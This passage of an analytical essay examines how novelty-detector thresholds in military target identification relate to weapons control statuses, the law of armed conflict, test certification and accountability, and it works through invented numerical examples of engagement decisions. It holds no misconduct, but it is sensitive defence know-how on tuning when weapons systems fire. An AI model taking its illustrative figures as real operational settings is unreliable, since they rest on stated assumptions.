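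Weapons control statuses are simpler. *Machines Under Command*, a 2026 opinion essay in The American Mind, gives the definitions in the middle column below. The last column follows from them.

| Status | When a crew may fire | May it fire at a contact it can't identify? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | In self-defence or on a specific order | Only in those cases |
| Tight | At targets positively identified as hostile | No |
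| Free | At any target not positively identified as friendly | Yes |

Units under the same commander may have different weapons control statuses at the same time. In the Gulf War, American ground and naval air defences could stay at weapons tight because Iraq posed little threat from the air, and no coalition aircraft was shot down by friendly fire. The Defense Science Board warned that friendly fire from the ground and sea could have become a serious problem if Iraqi aircraft had forced commanders to relax that status.

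### Working back from an order to a cost ratio

A commander who orders weapons tight accepts that some enemies will get through in order to avoid shooting friends and civilians, and one who orders weapons free accepts the opposite risk. The best threshold depends on how the commander weighs those two errors, so it should change when the order does. Deriving the threshold from the rules of engagement would also spare a crew under attack from adjusting a second control, and it would prevent a battery from switching to weapons tight with its detector still on an insensitive setting.

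The Defense Science Board described the same trade-off in terms of casualties. A force that never fires loses many people to the enemy but none to friendly fire, while a force that fires at everything kills many of its own people. Total casualties are lowest somewhere between these extremes. The board also thought that rules of engagement "might include thresholds for the statistical indications" that identification systems produce.

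But the board added that commanders cannot see these casualty curves, so they have to choose the rules by judgement. Software cannot recover the weights behind that judgement from the order. Suppose "positively identified" means 95% sure. A crew that fires only above 95% treats a wrongful engagement as 19 times as bad as a failure to engage. Under weapons free, the same crew fires at anything with more than a 5% chance of being hostile, which treats a failure to engage as 19 times as bad as a wrongful engagement. If "positively" means 99%, both ratios are 99. The order has the same wording in both cases, so it shows which way the weights change but not by how much.

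Weapons hold does not fit on this scale. Under hold, a crew needs an order to fire even when it is certain a target is hostile, unless it is defending itself. A commander might choose hold because a friendly squadron is returning or because a ceasefire is close, and neither reason bears on how readily a detector should flag unfamiliar objects.

Other rules list the sources a pilot must have rather than set a threshold on the strength of the evidence. With Ralston's invented figures, the likelihood ratio is 54 for an aircraft that fails to answer the query and that both the radar and the track network identify as hostile. It is 120 for an aircraft that an observer, the radar and the network all identify as hostile. Under the Gulf War rule, a pilot with no interrogator may not fire in either case, although the evidence is stronger in the second.

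Many rules of engagement are also classified, so the developers who would write the conversion might not be allowed to read them. Somebody in the theatre would then have to write it, probably in a hurry. The board found the process of writing rules for combat identification "somewhat ad hoc" in many areas, in planning as well as training.

Tying the threshold to the rules of engagement can also be circular. As the board pointed out, better identification lets a commander loosen the rules. Suppose a commander goes from weapons tight to weapons free partly because the novelty detector has been catching unfamiliar civilian aircraft. If the change of status automatically raises the threshold, the detector stops catching them, which removes part of the commander's reason for the change.

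### Hostile objects and unfamiliar ones

Rules of engagement are about hostility, but a novelty detector measures only unfamiliarity. The Defense Science Board noted that both sides in a regional war may fly Mirages or F-16s. A detector trained on F-16s would not be expected to flag an enemy one. Novelty detection also might not have helped in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they wrongly believed was descending to attack. Airliners are common on radar, and the ship's computers had correctly shown this one climbing.

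The link between the two ideas can be written down. Suppose a flag makes a battery hold fire, and consider only the objects that the classifier has labeled hostile. Let W be the harm of a wrongful engagement, F the harm of failing to engage an enemy, and h the share of unfamiliar objects that really are hostile. A nuisance alert spares a real enemy and costs F. A missed novelty leads to a shot, which costs W if the object is not hostile. If it is hostile, the miss was lucky, because a flag would have cost F. The cost ratio is therefore

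(1 − h) × W/F − h

Take weapons tight with "positively" meaning 95%, so that W/F is 19, and let 1 in 100 of these objects be unfamiliar. The least-cost thresholds, with the same two normal curves as before, are:

| Share of unfamiliar objects that are hostile | Cost ratio | Threshold | Novelties missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 1.88 | 45% |
| 50% | 9 | 2.20 | 58% |
| 90% | 1 | 3.30 | 90% |

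The order is "weapons tight" in every row. The first row might suit a peacekeeping mission with heavy civilian traffic, and the last might suit the opening week of a war in which the enemy is introducing new drones. Intelligence officers might be able to estimate h, but a control status does not include it, so the threshold cannot be set from the status alone.

### An unfamiliar object under weapons free

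Under weapons free, setting the threshold by the formula would in effect switch the detector off. If a failure to engage is 19 times as bad as a wrongful engagement, W/F is 1/19, and the cost ratio is negative whenever more than 5% of unfamiliar objects are hostile. Holding fire on flagged objects then does more harm than good at any threshold. Even if none of the unfamiliar objects were hostile, the least-cost threshold would be 4.77, and the detector would miss 99.7% of novelties.

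Weapons free is also the status under which an unfamiliar civilian aircraft is in the most danger. If the classifier labels a new type of air ambulance as an enemy drone, nothing in the order stops the crew from firing. The status makes sense only if the commander has good reason to think almost nothing civilian is in the area, and that belief may be wrong or out of date.

The detector can help test the order's assumption about how empty the area is. Suppose a platform scores 2,000 inputs an hour with a threshold of 2.33, and 1 input in 100 is novel. It produces about 27 flags an hour. If civilian traffic moves in and 1 input in 20 becomes novel, the number rises to about 56. Haze or a new radar mode could cause a similar rise, so somebody would have to look at a few of the flagged objects before drawing a conclusion. Still, a doubling gives the commander a reason to question the assumption,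 and the commander would not get that warning if the order had switched the detector off.

The cost ratio also changes if the flag triggers a response with a smaller penalty than holding fire. Suppose it triggers an automatic second identification check that always settles what the object is and carries a hundredth of the penalty for failing to engage. If half the unfamiliar objects are hostile, the cost ratio under weapons free is about 1.6, compared with a negative ratio when the flag holds fire. The check is therefore worth making for the most unusual objects, even though holding fire is not. No real check settles every case, but a quick one may be good enough to justify keeping the detector on.

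### Moving the threshold or changing what follows a flag

Designers could connect the rules to the detector in two ways. They could store a threshold for each status, so that an order changes which objects the detector flags. Or they could fix the threshold and let the order decide what a flag does. The fixed-threshold version might work like this:

| Status | Effect of a flag |
|---|---|
| Hold | The display marks the contact as unfamiliar, and any request for permission to fire carries the warning |
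| Tight | The classifier's label no longer counts as positive identification, so the crew needs another source |
| Free | The system makes a quick second check and reports the flag to whoever set the status, but does not stop the crew from firing |

The closest documented attempt to put rules of engagement into software works in a similar way. It is a design for the F/A-18 fighter, described in Hamilton's (1999) master's thesis, *Incorporation of airborne target identification information within a multi-source integration interface*. The aircraft's computers had merged data from several sensors since 1993, and the number of sensors that could identify other aircraft was growing. A working group had made little progress on adding identification to the merged picture when Hamilton took over the problem.

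Hamilton's design let pilots program the rules before a flight by selecting the identification sensors that theatre commanders accepted as valid. The tactical displays then showed the identification together with the status of the rules. The thesis reports that this greatly reduced pilots' workload, and the design went into a later version of the aircraft's software.

The pilot enters a list of acceptable sources, which is much easier to copy from an order than a cost ratio. A novelty detector could work with such a list. The pilot would mark the classifier as a valid source, and a flag from the detector would remove it for that contact.

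The Phalanx gun, used to defend ships against incoming missiles, has a similar switch, which changes who decides to fire. According to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an operator facing too many threats can let the software target and hit them automatically.

The American Mind essay would extend the statuses to autonomous weapons in general. Blaze Media reprinted it and credited it to Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative American think tank. Thibeau proposes that the responsible commander set a status for each autonomous system, within limits that military doctrine bases on how hard it is to tell targets from civilians. A system hunting warships in a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, with little civilian traffic, could operate at tight or free. A system in the crowded streets of Tehran would be at hold, with a human authorising each engagement.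 Thibeau argues that commanders can be trusted with this because they already set the same statuses for human crews, and because a status is a decision "with a name and an owner".

The proposal is easy to understand and uses words that crews already know, but it omits the step that matters most for a threshold, which is turning each status into a number. At weapons tight, a human crew knows from training and experience what "positively identified" means, whereas software needs someone to set a value. The essay is also an argument about what doctrine should be, and it relies on the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which may not last. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

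In the running example, moving the threshold would lower the penalty by roughly a fifth on either mission, compared with keeping the default of 1.64 and having the air-defence battery only log its flags. This estimate assumes that novel scores average 2. The reduction disappears for air defence if they average 1, and for the strike if they average 3, so a wrong assumption could cancel the gain.

A fixed threshold is easier for a crew to follow. When the threshold changes with the weapons control status, a contact marked unfamiliar at weapons tight may no longer be marked at weapons free, even though the contact itself has not changed. An operator might reasonably conclude that the system has identified it.

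A fixed threshold low enough for the most cautious mission produces more flags on the others. Designers could handle this by making the response depend on the score. An air-defence battery, for example, could log everything above 1.0 and make a second check only above 2.5. But each of these steps is also a threshold that somebody has to choose. For most units, a low fixed threshold with a few simple responses looks like the better starting point, with moving thresholds reserved for missions where testers have good evidence about the novelties crews will meet.

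### The legal floor

Whichever design a force uses, its orders have to stay within the law of armed conflict. The main rules on doubt are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The ICRC's *Civilian person* restates this rule. Article 52 requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not being used for military action. Article 57 requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that their targets are military, and to cancel an attack if they learn that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

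The protocol had 175 parties in June 2025, according to Wikiwand's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. The treaty therefore does not bind several of the states most likely to field these detectors. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, contains much of the same law. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, a legal analysis of autonomous weapons, treat the duty of precaution as customary. They write that lawyers generally regard the presumption about persons as customary too, but report disagreement about the presumption for objects.

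That presumption protects only objects that are normally civilian, such as houses and schools, but a novelty flag means the software cannot tell what the object normally is. For an unfamiliar truck, the attacker would have to fall back on the general rule, which Schmitt and Thurnher describe as a ban on attacks based on an unreasonable conclusion that an object is military. Article 50 still applies to any people in the truck.

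These duties apply at every control status, so weapons free does not remove them. Schmitt and Thurnher discuss an autonomous weapon that can distinguish military aircraft from civilian ones. They consider it clearly unlawful to use the weapon without activating the relevant sensors where civilian aircraft might be present. By the same reasoning, a commander would find it hard to defend switching off a working novelty detector in such a place, and setting the threshold to 4.77 is nearly the same as switching it off.

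However, the law does not set a threshold. Canada's declaration on joining the protocol, reproduced in the Dutch government's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, defines "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances, "including humanitarian and military considerations". A battery commander could argue that 1,571 false flags in every 10,000 inputs would overwhelm the crew and endanger the people it is protecting. The ICRC acknowledges that the meaning of "feasible" remains controversial in many cases. A reasonable reading is that a crew must take a flag seriously when it has time to look again, and that commanders need a military reason for setting the detector's sensitivity below what the crew can handle.

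### Whether a tuned threshold can satisfy a duty about doubt

Lawyers disagree about whether software can apply the rule on doubt at all. Kwik and colleagues (2022) note that states, international organisations and commentators all accept that weapons using AI must comply with humanitarian law, but dispute whether engineers can design them to do so.

Schmitt and Thurnher think a weapon's software could, at least in principle, judge whether there is too much doubt to attack. They point out that some doubt is always present, and that it bars an attack only when it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances. The software could assign values to what the sensors detect. The estimated probability that a target is a combatant would fall if the target were small enough to be a child and rise if it were firing a weapon. The weapon would not attack once doubt reached a set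 level.

Humans would choose the acceptable level of doubt. If it were fixed during development, commanders could use the weapon only where that level was reasonable. If it were adjustable, they could set it before launch or change it remotely, for instance after reports of displaced civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher would accept more doubt on a "hot" battlefield than in a quiet area, and more about vehicles driving towards friendly forces than about vehicles driving away. Ideally, they write, the commander could adjust these values.

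They also see the coded limits as more like rules of engagement than legal thresholds. They expect a force to set its limits well inside what the law allows, because no human is there to catch an error. On this view, complying with the coded limit does not by itself mean a commander has complied with the law. The legal test is whether the decision to use the weapon in that place, with those settings, was reasonable.

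Human Rights Watch, whose report *Losing Humanity* Schmitt and Thurnher answer at length, objects that a robot lacks the human qualities needed to assess a person's intentions. Wagner, another critic they cite, concludes that autonomous weapons could be lawful only in "the rarest of circumstances". Herbach suggests that keeping humans in the loop may be the only way to ensure compliance. *Double Elevation* goes further and defends a law of war that is "irreducible to algorithm" and leaves room for judgement in the particular situation.

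*Targeting people* (2019), by the campaign group Article 36, makes a more concrete objection about evidence. It argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to reverse the presumption that a person is a civilian, even in combination with data on the person's clothing, gestures, height and location.

Other scholars reply that the critics ask too much. Wood (2026) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the critics misunderstand the legal principle and define autonomous weapons too broadly. Schmitt and Thurnher note that people also make fatal identification errors. In 1994, American F-15 pilots flew close past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down.

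For novelty detectors, the objection about evidence seems the strongest. Schmitt and Thurnher's proposal depends on software that can calculate how likely a target is to be lawful. Converting a novelty score into a probability requires knowing how novel inputs score, which nobody can measure in advance. Their method is therefore weakest for the novel objects that the detector is meant to find.

The lack of a flag is poor evidence as well. At a threshold of 1.0, about 0.2% of unflagged inputs are novel if 1 input in 100 is novel overall, and about 4.5%, or one in 22, if 1 in 5 is. A familiar pickup truck may also be carrying a family. The detector does not measure status, so a crew cannot rely on a missing flag to remove doubt about it.

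A flag, by contrast, is a legitimate reason for doubt, and a threshold can make sure that crews or software act on it consistently. The objectors are right that this does not fulfil the duty, and Schmitt and Thurnher do not claim that it does. They leave the judgement with the commander, who has to understand the values built into the system as well as its range and weapons.

That judgement gets harder as time passes. Schmitt and Thurnher warn that the risk of results the commander did not expect grows with the time since a human last set the parameters. A drone might launch under weapons free to patrol an empty road and still be circling, with its radio link jammed, when refugees arrive. The fixed-threshold design can limit this danger without recalculating anything on board. If the link fails or the order expires, the drone returns to its weapons-hold response and does not fire until someone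 can contact it again.

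## Who should choose the threshold

The developers, the government's testers or the commander who uses the detector could decide which threshold, or which response to a flag, each weapons control status means. Each knows something the others don't, but also has an incentive that could lead to a bad choice.

### The case for developers

Developers always choose a threshold, because the software ships with a default, and busy crews may never change it. Developers also understand the scores best, because they know which measurements feed into a score, which vehicles appear in the training images, and how far the scores moved after the last update. If one company sets one threshold for a whole fleet, analysts can also compare flags from different units.

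According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), developers generally cannot work out for themselves which errors a particular mission can tolerate. A model that maximises a generic measure such as F1 will almost never be ideal for operations. Even the knee of the ROC curve, where the two error rates seem best balanced, may be the wrong operating point.

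Developers also have a product to sell, so they may favor a threshold that demonstrates well. Suppose a company demonstrates its detector for an hour on 2,000 inputs, including five staged novelties so odd that their scores average 5. At a threshold of 3.0, the detector would catch all five in about nine demonstrations out of ten, with only about three nuisance alerts. In service, where novel scores average 2, the same threshold would miss 84% of novelties. A threshold of 1.0, which suits the strike mission, would produce more than 300 nuisance alerts during the demonstration.

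A contract can also push developers in the opposite direction. The guidebook describes a hypothetical sensor that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards a high probability of detecting an attack, training will penalise missed attacks heavily, and the false-alarm rate may rise until no unit can use the sensor. The department therefore wants testers to find out what developers are maximising and what the contract pays them for.

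### The case for testers

Government testers have no product to sell, and they can measure a detector on novelties that its developers had no chance to tune it for. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires a separate test set that testers withhold from developers and that includes out-of-distribution samples.

Some testers also work close to the mission. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), on AI in the US Department of the Air Force, distinguishes developmental testing, which checks whether a system meets its technical specifications, from operational testing, which measures whether typical personnel can accomplish a mission with it under realistic conditions. An operational tester who has watched crews respond to alerts may know better than any developer how many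 they can handle.

Bassham, Bauer and Miller (2006) thought that the evaluation methods of the time did not necessarily ensure that the warfighter would get the better classifier. In *Automatic Target Recognition System Evaluation Using Decision Analysis Techniques*, they proposed a method that considers both the evaluator's and the warfighter's perspectives.

Two imaginary novelty detectors show how the two perspectives can differ. Detector A, from the running example, gives novel inputs scores with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Detector B gives them scores with a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 2. An evaluator who ranks detectors by the area under the ROC curve would choose A, which has 92% to B's 84%. An air-defence crew that can accept flags on only 1% of familiar inputs would do better with B, which catches 47% of novelties at that setting, compared with 37% for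 A. A strike crew that accepts flags on 16% of familiar inputs should prefer A, which catches 84% of novelties to B's 73%.

The main problem with having testers choose the threshold is that they finish most of their work before the mission exists. A tester who fixes one threshold for the next three years has to guess both the cost ratio and the prior. Under the manual, testers are to build the separate test set from existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses for defence planning, but an enemy may not follow them. The National Academies committee called it certain that fielded AI models will encounter conditions missing from their training data.

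Testers may also lack the capacity. In 2023 the committee concluded that the Department of the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI. One speaker told it, "We are not classically trained to do this [type of] T&E." The Pentagon has since issued the manual and guidebooks, so the finding may be out of date.

### The case for commanders

Commanders know what is at stake and are responsible for the mission. They also know how many people they can spare to check alerts. They can change a setting within minutes in response to events that testers could not have predicted, such as a hospital convoy crossing the target area at noon.

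The errors commanders learn about are mostly nuisance alerts. During a ten-hour watch, a platform that scores 2,000 inputs an hour at the default threshold of 1.64 will raise about 1,000 of them. If 1 input in 100 is novel, it will also miss about 72 novelties, and the crew may never find out about any of them. A commander who adjusts the setting from experience will therefore tend to raise the threshold. An occasional miss that everybody notices can have the opposite effect, as when the Chinese balloon led NORAD to make its radar filters more sensitive.

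Commanders also seldom see the error curve. A commander asked only whether the crew would like fewer false alarms will probably say yes. The question should be whether cutting false alarms from 500 to 63 per 10,000 inputs is worth missing 69 of every 100 novelties instead of 36. Some commanders would still say yes, and in air defence they might be right, but they would know what they were giving up. The miss figures depend on an assumption about how the detector scores novel inputs.

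The operator who has to clear the alerts is probably under the most pressure to reduce them, so someone a level or two higher should set the threshold. That person can hear the operator's complaints but doesn't have to silence each alarm.

### A division of labour

No one person has to choose the threshold, because the inputs to the least-cost rule come from different kinds of knowledge. Developers supply the scores, testers supply the ROC curve and a certified range, intelligence staff estimate the prior, and the commander states the cost ratio. Software then computes the threshold. If 1 input in 100 is novel and the commander's cost ratio is 20, the threshold in the running example is 1.80. The table shows the effect of an error by each contributor.

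| Contributor | Contribution | Example of an error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | A score for every input | An update adds 0.5 to every score and nobody tells the crew | Nuisance alerts rise from 3.6% to 9.7% of familiar inputs |
| Testers | ROC curve and certified range | Novel scores average 1, not 2 | The detector misses 79% of novelties, not 42% |
| Intelligence staff | Prior | 1 input in 20 is novel, not 1 in 100 | The threshold should be 0.97 |
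| Commander | Cost ratio | A miss is really as bad as 99 nuisance alerts | The threshold should be 1.00 |

Under this arrangement, each group supplies only what it is best placed to know, and there is a record of who supplied which number. The Department of Defense recommends something similar to part of this. In its guidebook, it makes testers responsible for verifying that a classifier's training reflects how warfighters weigh the two kinds of error, and notes that testers will generally have to talk to warfighters to do so.

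Its weakest point is the testers' contribution, because nobody can measure how future novelties will score. Testers have to choose stand-ins, and that choice can matter as much as any number in the table. Intelligence staff could improve the choice by telling testers which new vehicles and drones an opponent is developing, so that the stand-ins resemble them.

Safety margins can also compound. Suppose the intelligence officer doubles the estimated prior to be safe, and the commander, unaware of this, doubles the cost ratio for the same reason. The threshold falls from 1.80 to 1.10 and nuisance alerts nearly quadruple, which neither of them intended. Everyone should therefore give their best estimate and leave any margin to the commander, who can add it once.

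A commander might also state a high cost ratio and then lower it to get fewer alerts. A platform that scores 2,000 inputs an hour raises about 314 nuisance alerts an hour at a ratio of 99 and about 13 at a ratio of 5. Lowering the ratio somewhat is legitimate, because alerts do more harm when they come close together, but a ratio of 5 would no longer reflect how bad the commander thinks a miss is.

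Designers could prevent this by asking for the ratio and a workload limit separately. With a ratio of 99 and a limit of 100 nuisance alerts an hour, the threshold would be about 1.64, and the screen would show that the workload limit had determined it. The detector would miss 36% of novelties, compared with 16% at the threshold based on the ratio alone. Headquarters could then see how many more novelties the unit was missing because it was short of analysts, and might send more analysts.

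Testers can help choose the threshold only if they can see the detector's scores. The guidebook notes that in some programmes the government cannot query the machine-learning model on its own. If a detector reports only flags, testers have to repeat each run for every threshold they want to assess. The Department of Defense's manual tells test organisations to work with the programme manager on contracts that give them access to models and training data. A contract for a novelty detector should also require the software to log every raw score.

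### What testing can certify

Testers can evaluate every threshold from a single set of trials, because an input's score doesn't depend on the threshold. They run familiar and novel inputs through the detector once and record the scores. The miss rate at a threshold of 1.0 is the share of novel inputs that scored 1.0 or less, and testers can calculate the rate at 2.49 from the same scores.

Counting is even simpler for a certified range. If testers set a maximum for each error rate, they need to check the miss rate only at the top of the range and the nuisance-alert rate only at the bottom, because every setting in between will then meet both limits.

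#### How many novel trials

Familiar inputs are plentiful, so the number of novel trials usually limits the evidence. Suppose testers want to show that a detector misses fewer than 5% of novelties. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of detecting 59 independent novelties in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. Fifty-nine trials without a miss are therefore the fewest that support the claim with 95% confidence.

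| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Misses fewer than 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Misses fewer than 1% | 299 | 473 |

A good detector can easily fail the shorter test. One with a true miss rate of 1% has only about a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a miss. It has about a 76% chance of passing a test of 93 trials that allows one miss. The testers have to choose the number of trials and allowed misses beforehand, because the table's figures don't hold if they keep adding trials until the result looks good.

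The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers photograph 12 unfamiliar vehicle types from five angles each, and the detector catches all 60 images. If it tends to catch either every image of a type or none, the test amounts to 12 trials, which is only enough to support a claim that the detector misses fewer than 22% of types. That claim holds only if future novelties resemble those 12 types as a group.

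The detector in the running example could not pass a 5% test at any practical setting, because it would need a threshold of about 0.36, at which it flags 36% of familiar inputs. Testers would have to certify a weaker claim, and the number of trials would then affect how wide the range could be.

Suppose they decide that the detector may miss at most 40% of novelties and flag at most 10% of familiar inputs. If the error rates were known exactly, thresholds from 1.28 to 1.75 would meet both limits. With 100 novel trials, the testers can be 95% confident of meeting the miss limit only if they count 31 misses or fewer, which would typically lower the top of the range to about 1.50. With 1,000 trials, the top would be about 1.68.

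A commander who wants to know the miss rate at any threshold needs more test data than one who asks about a single threshold. If the detector misses 16 of 100 novelties at a threshold chosen beforehand, the testers can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 23%. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a margin that holds for every threshold at once. With 100 trials that margin is 12 percentage points, which raises the upper limit in this example to 28%.

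#### Retesting the crew

Testers cannot tell from recorded scores how a crew will behave, so they have to watch crews at each setting. Crews will probably treat the 1,655 flags per 10,000 inputs at a threshold of 1.0 differently from the 94 at 2.49.

The Department of Defense discusses a similar problem in runtime assurance, where a monitor switches from a machine-learning model to a more dependable substitute when the model appears unreliable. If the substitute is a human operator, testers have to check for problems with attention, fatigue, response time and bias. If a human does the monitoring, it has to remain effective under both heavy workload and boredom. The threshold may contribute to either condition, since the crew may be overloaded if the detector is very sensitive or bored if it is very insensitive.

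The least sensitive settings take longest to test. Suppose testers want to see how a crew handles 59 real flags on a platform that scores 2,000 inputs an hour, 1 in 100 of them novel. This takes about three and a half hours at a threshold of 1.0 and about nine and a half at 2.49. Testers could shorten the session by planting extra novelties, but a larger share of the flags would then be real than on a mission, and the crew might trust them more.

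Testers should probably also use different crews for different settings, since a crew that has learned to ignore alerts at one setting may keep doing so at the next. These are reasons to offer a few named presets instead of a free dial, because testers could run crew trials at each of four presets but not at every point on a continuous scale.

#### How long a certificate lasts

After a software update, testers can recompute the curve from the recorded inputs within hours. They need to repeat the crew trials only if the update changes what the crew sees or how often the detector flags an input.

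Choosing a threshold is harder in a new theatre, because the recorded inputs no longer represent what the platform encounters. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written partly by people from the Pentagon's AI office, defines assurance as grounds for confidence in a system "while operating within its defined scope". It describes revalidation as essential, either at intervals or after particular events. A certified range should therefore come with a list of events that suspend it, such as a move to a new theatre or the appearance of a new type of enemy drone.

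The National Academies committee noted that many forward units will lack the bandwidth to send data home and will probably need people trained to retrain and retest models on the spot. For a novelty detector, the simplest retest is to score a few hundred inputs confirmed to be familiar and check the rate of nuisance alerts.

### Three hard cases

#### A change in mid-mission

Suppose a drone is surveying a road when its commander orders it to support a strike, and the cost ratio rises from 20 to 99. In theory, the division of labour makes this easy to handle, because only one of the four contributions changes. The commander enters the new ratio, and the threshold falls from 1.80 to 1.00.

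The crew notices the change at once, because nuisance alerts rise from about 71 an hour to 314. Unless the commander has arranged for more people to check them, the crew may catch fewer novelties with the new setting than with the old one.

The inputs scored before the change also need checking. In the previous hour, the detector let through about 248 inputs that scored between 1.00 and 1.80, and about five of them were novel. Checking them all would take about four hours at a minute each, so the crew could start with images of the place it is about to strike.

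If the platform may lose its radio link, the commander should set the ratio for each phase before launch. The developers can then store both thresholds on board, and testers can check that the drone switches between them correctly.

#### Two units in the same airspace

Suppose a battery defending an air base under missile attack uses a cost ratio of 5 and a threshold of 2.49, and a neighbouring battery near an airliner route uses a ratio of 99 and a threshold of 1.00. An unfamiliar aircraft scores 1.8. The second battery's detector flags the aircraft and the battery holds fire, while the first battery gets no flag and may shoot.

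The two commanders can reasonably use different cost ratios, because a needless hold does more harm at the air base. Both are watching the same traffic, so they should use the same prior, and one intelligence office should issue that estimate for the area.

But where both batteries can reach the same aircraft, the second battery's more cautious threshold adds little protection. If both detectors produce the same score and each battery would shoot at anything labelled hostile and not flagged, an unfamiliar aircraft wrongly labelled hostile is safe only when both detectors flag it. That happens 31% of the time, the same as if both batteries used 2.49. If a flag from either detector stopped both batteries, 84% of these aircraft would be safe, but the air base's battery would hold fire on 16% of familiar enemy aircraft, compared with 0.6% at its own threshold.

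Neither battery commander can settle this alone, so the officer who commands both should set one cost ratio for the area the batteries share and let each keep its own elsewhere. The batteries should also exchange scores as well as flags, so that the first battery can see that its neighbour's warning concerns a moderately unusual aircraft. If their detectors run different software, the raw scores won't be comparable, but the batteries can instead exchange the percentage of familiar inputs that score at least as high. For a score of 1.8, that is 3.6%.

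#### A setting outside the certified range

Suppose the testers have certified thresholds from 1.28 to 1.50, and an air-defence commander with dozens of missiles inbound asks for 2.49. The recorded scores already provide an estimate of 0.6% nuisance alerts and 69% misses at that setting. The testers have excluded that threshold either because the miss rate is too high or because no crew has tried it.

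If the objection to a threshold of 2.49 is its miss rate, the software should not block that setting while still letting the crew turn the detector off, since a detector that is off misses everything. The best argument for blocking it is that a crew may trust an unflagged contact more when it knows the detector is running. Testers can check this by running trials with crews at 2.49.

A commander who sets the threshold too low will soon notice the flood of alerts, but one who sets it too high may notice nothing. Where a flag only prompts a second look, it would be sensible to let the local commander go below the range but require a higher headquarters to approve anything above it. Taylor and colleagues plan a similar one-way limit for their car cameras. Where a flag makes a battery hold fire, a threshold that is too low can also be fatal before anyone corrects it, so departures in either direction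 need approval.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a method, task-based certification, that could turn such exceptions into approved settings. Testers approve an autonomous system only for tasks where they have proof that it is trustworthy, and they add tasks as evidence comes in, much as instructors qualify human operators step by step. For a detector, headquarters could approve a threshold of 2.49 for one night and have the platform log every score, and testers could use the log when they next review the range.

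### What the official texts contain

The December 2024 manual bears most directly on testers, because the guidebooks only offer guidance. In it, the Department of Defense requires test planners to list the measures they will re-evaluate after fielding, as the system and the threat change. Testers must also support monitoring in service, such as automated alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The manual does not mention thresholds or settings that operators can change. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, whereas many novelty detectors learn only from familiar data.

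The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook comes closer. It describes a decision threshold that developers can adjust in training and explains how the ROC curve shows the trade-off between true and false positives. Its section on runtime assurance includes a module that could check whether an input lies outside the range of the training data, which is a novelty detector's job. Testers must verify that such a monitor reliably identifies when the model is dependable, but the section does not explain how they should choose the monitor's own threshold.

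In its September 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense calls defining the boundary of safe behaviour and checking it in real time a significant challenge. It also recommends that the test interface let human operators set mission parameters. These could include a cost ratio, but the recommendation concerns test equipment and does not give field commanders control over a threshold.

Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, including those that point out possible targets to a human operator. Semi-autonomous weapons are generally exempt from the directive's senior review, so a weapon whose detector only advises a human crew would normally skip that review but still have to comply with the rest of the directive. The February guidebook summarises the reviews for autonomous weapons.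 Before development starts, a panel must verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and that test plans are adequate. Before fielding, reviewers check that testing is complete and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. None of these requirements specifies an error rate. A cost ratio set by the commander would fit the requirement about judgement, but so might a fixed threshold with a human reviewing each flag.

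Britain's nearest equivalent is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI. It requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, who would be a natural choice to approve the presets that units may use.

The American position may have changed in 2026, because the presidential memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 passed on 3 September. Programme offices that rely on the 2023 text should check which version is in force before deciding who may change a threshold.

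## Who answers when the chosen threshold fails

Suppose a drone is supporting a strike near a village, and its classifier labels an unfamiliar water truck a missile launcher. The novelty detector scores the truck below its threshold of 2.49, so it raises no flag. The crew fires and kills the driver. The mission's cost ratio was 99, which makes the least-cost threshold 1.0, so the detector was using a threshold suited to air defence.

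Any of three people could have set the threshold at 2.49. A developer might have fixed it at the factory because the first customer was an air-defence unit. The commander might have picked it from a certified range of 1.0 to 2.5. Or an operator, tired of alerts, might have raised it from 1.0 half an hour before the strike.

### What the setting contributed

In the running example, novel inputs score 2 on average, and the detector misses 68.8% of them at a threshold of 2.49 and 15.9% at 1.0. The other 52.9% would be caught only at the lower threshold. Given that the detector missed the truck at 2.49, the chance that it would have flagged the truck at 1.0 is therefore 52.9 / 68.8, or 77%.

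That figure depends on how novel inputs actually score. It is 46% if they average 1 and 93% if they average 3. Investigators don't need this estimate if the software stored the truck's score. If the score was 1.8, a threshold of 1.0 would certainly have produced a flag. If it was 0.7, that threshold would not have produced one, so the wrong setting made no difference to the driver.

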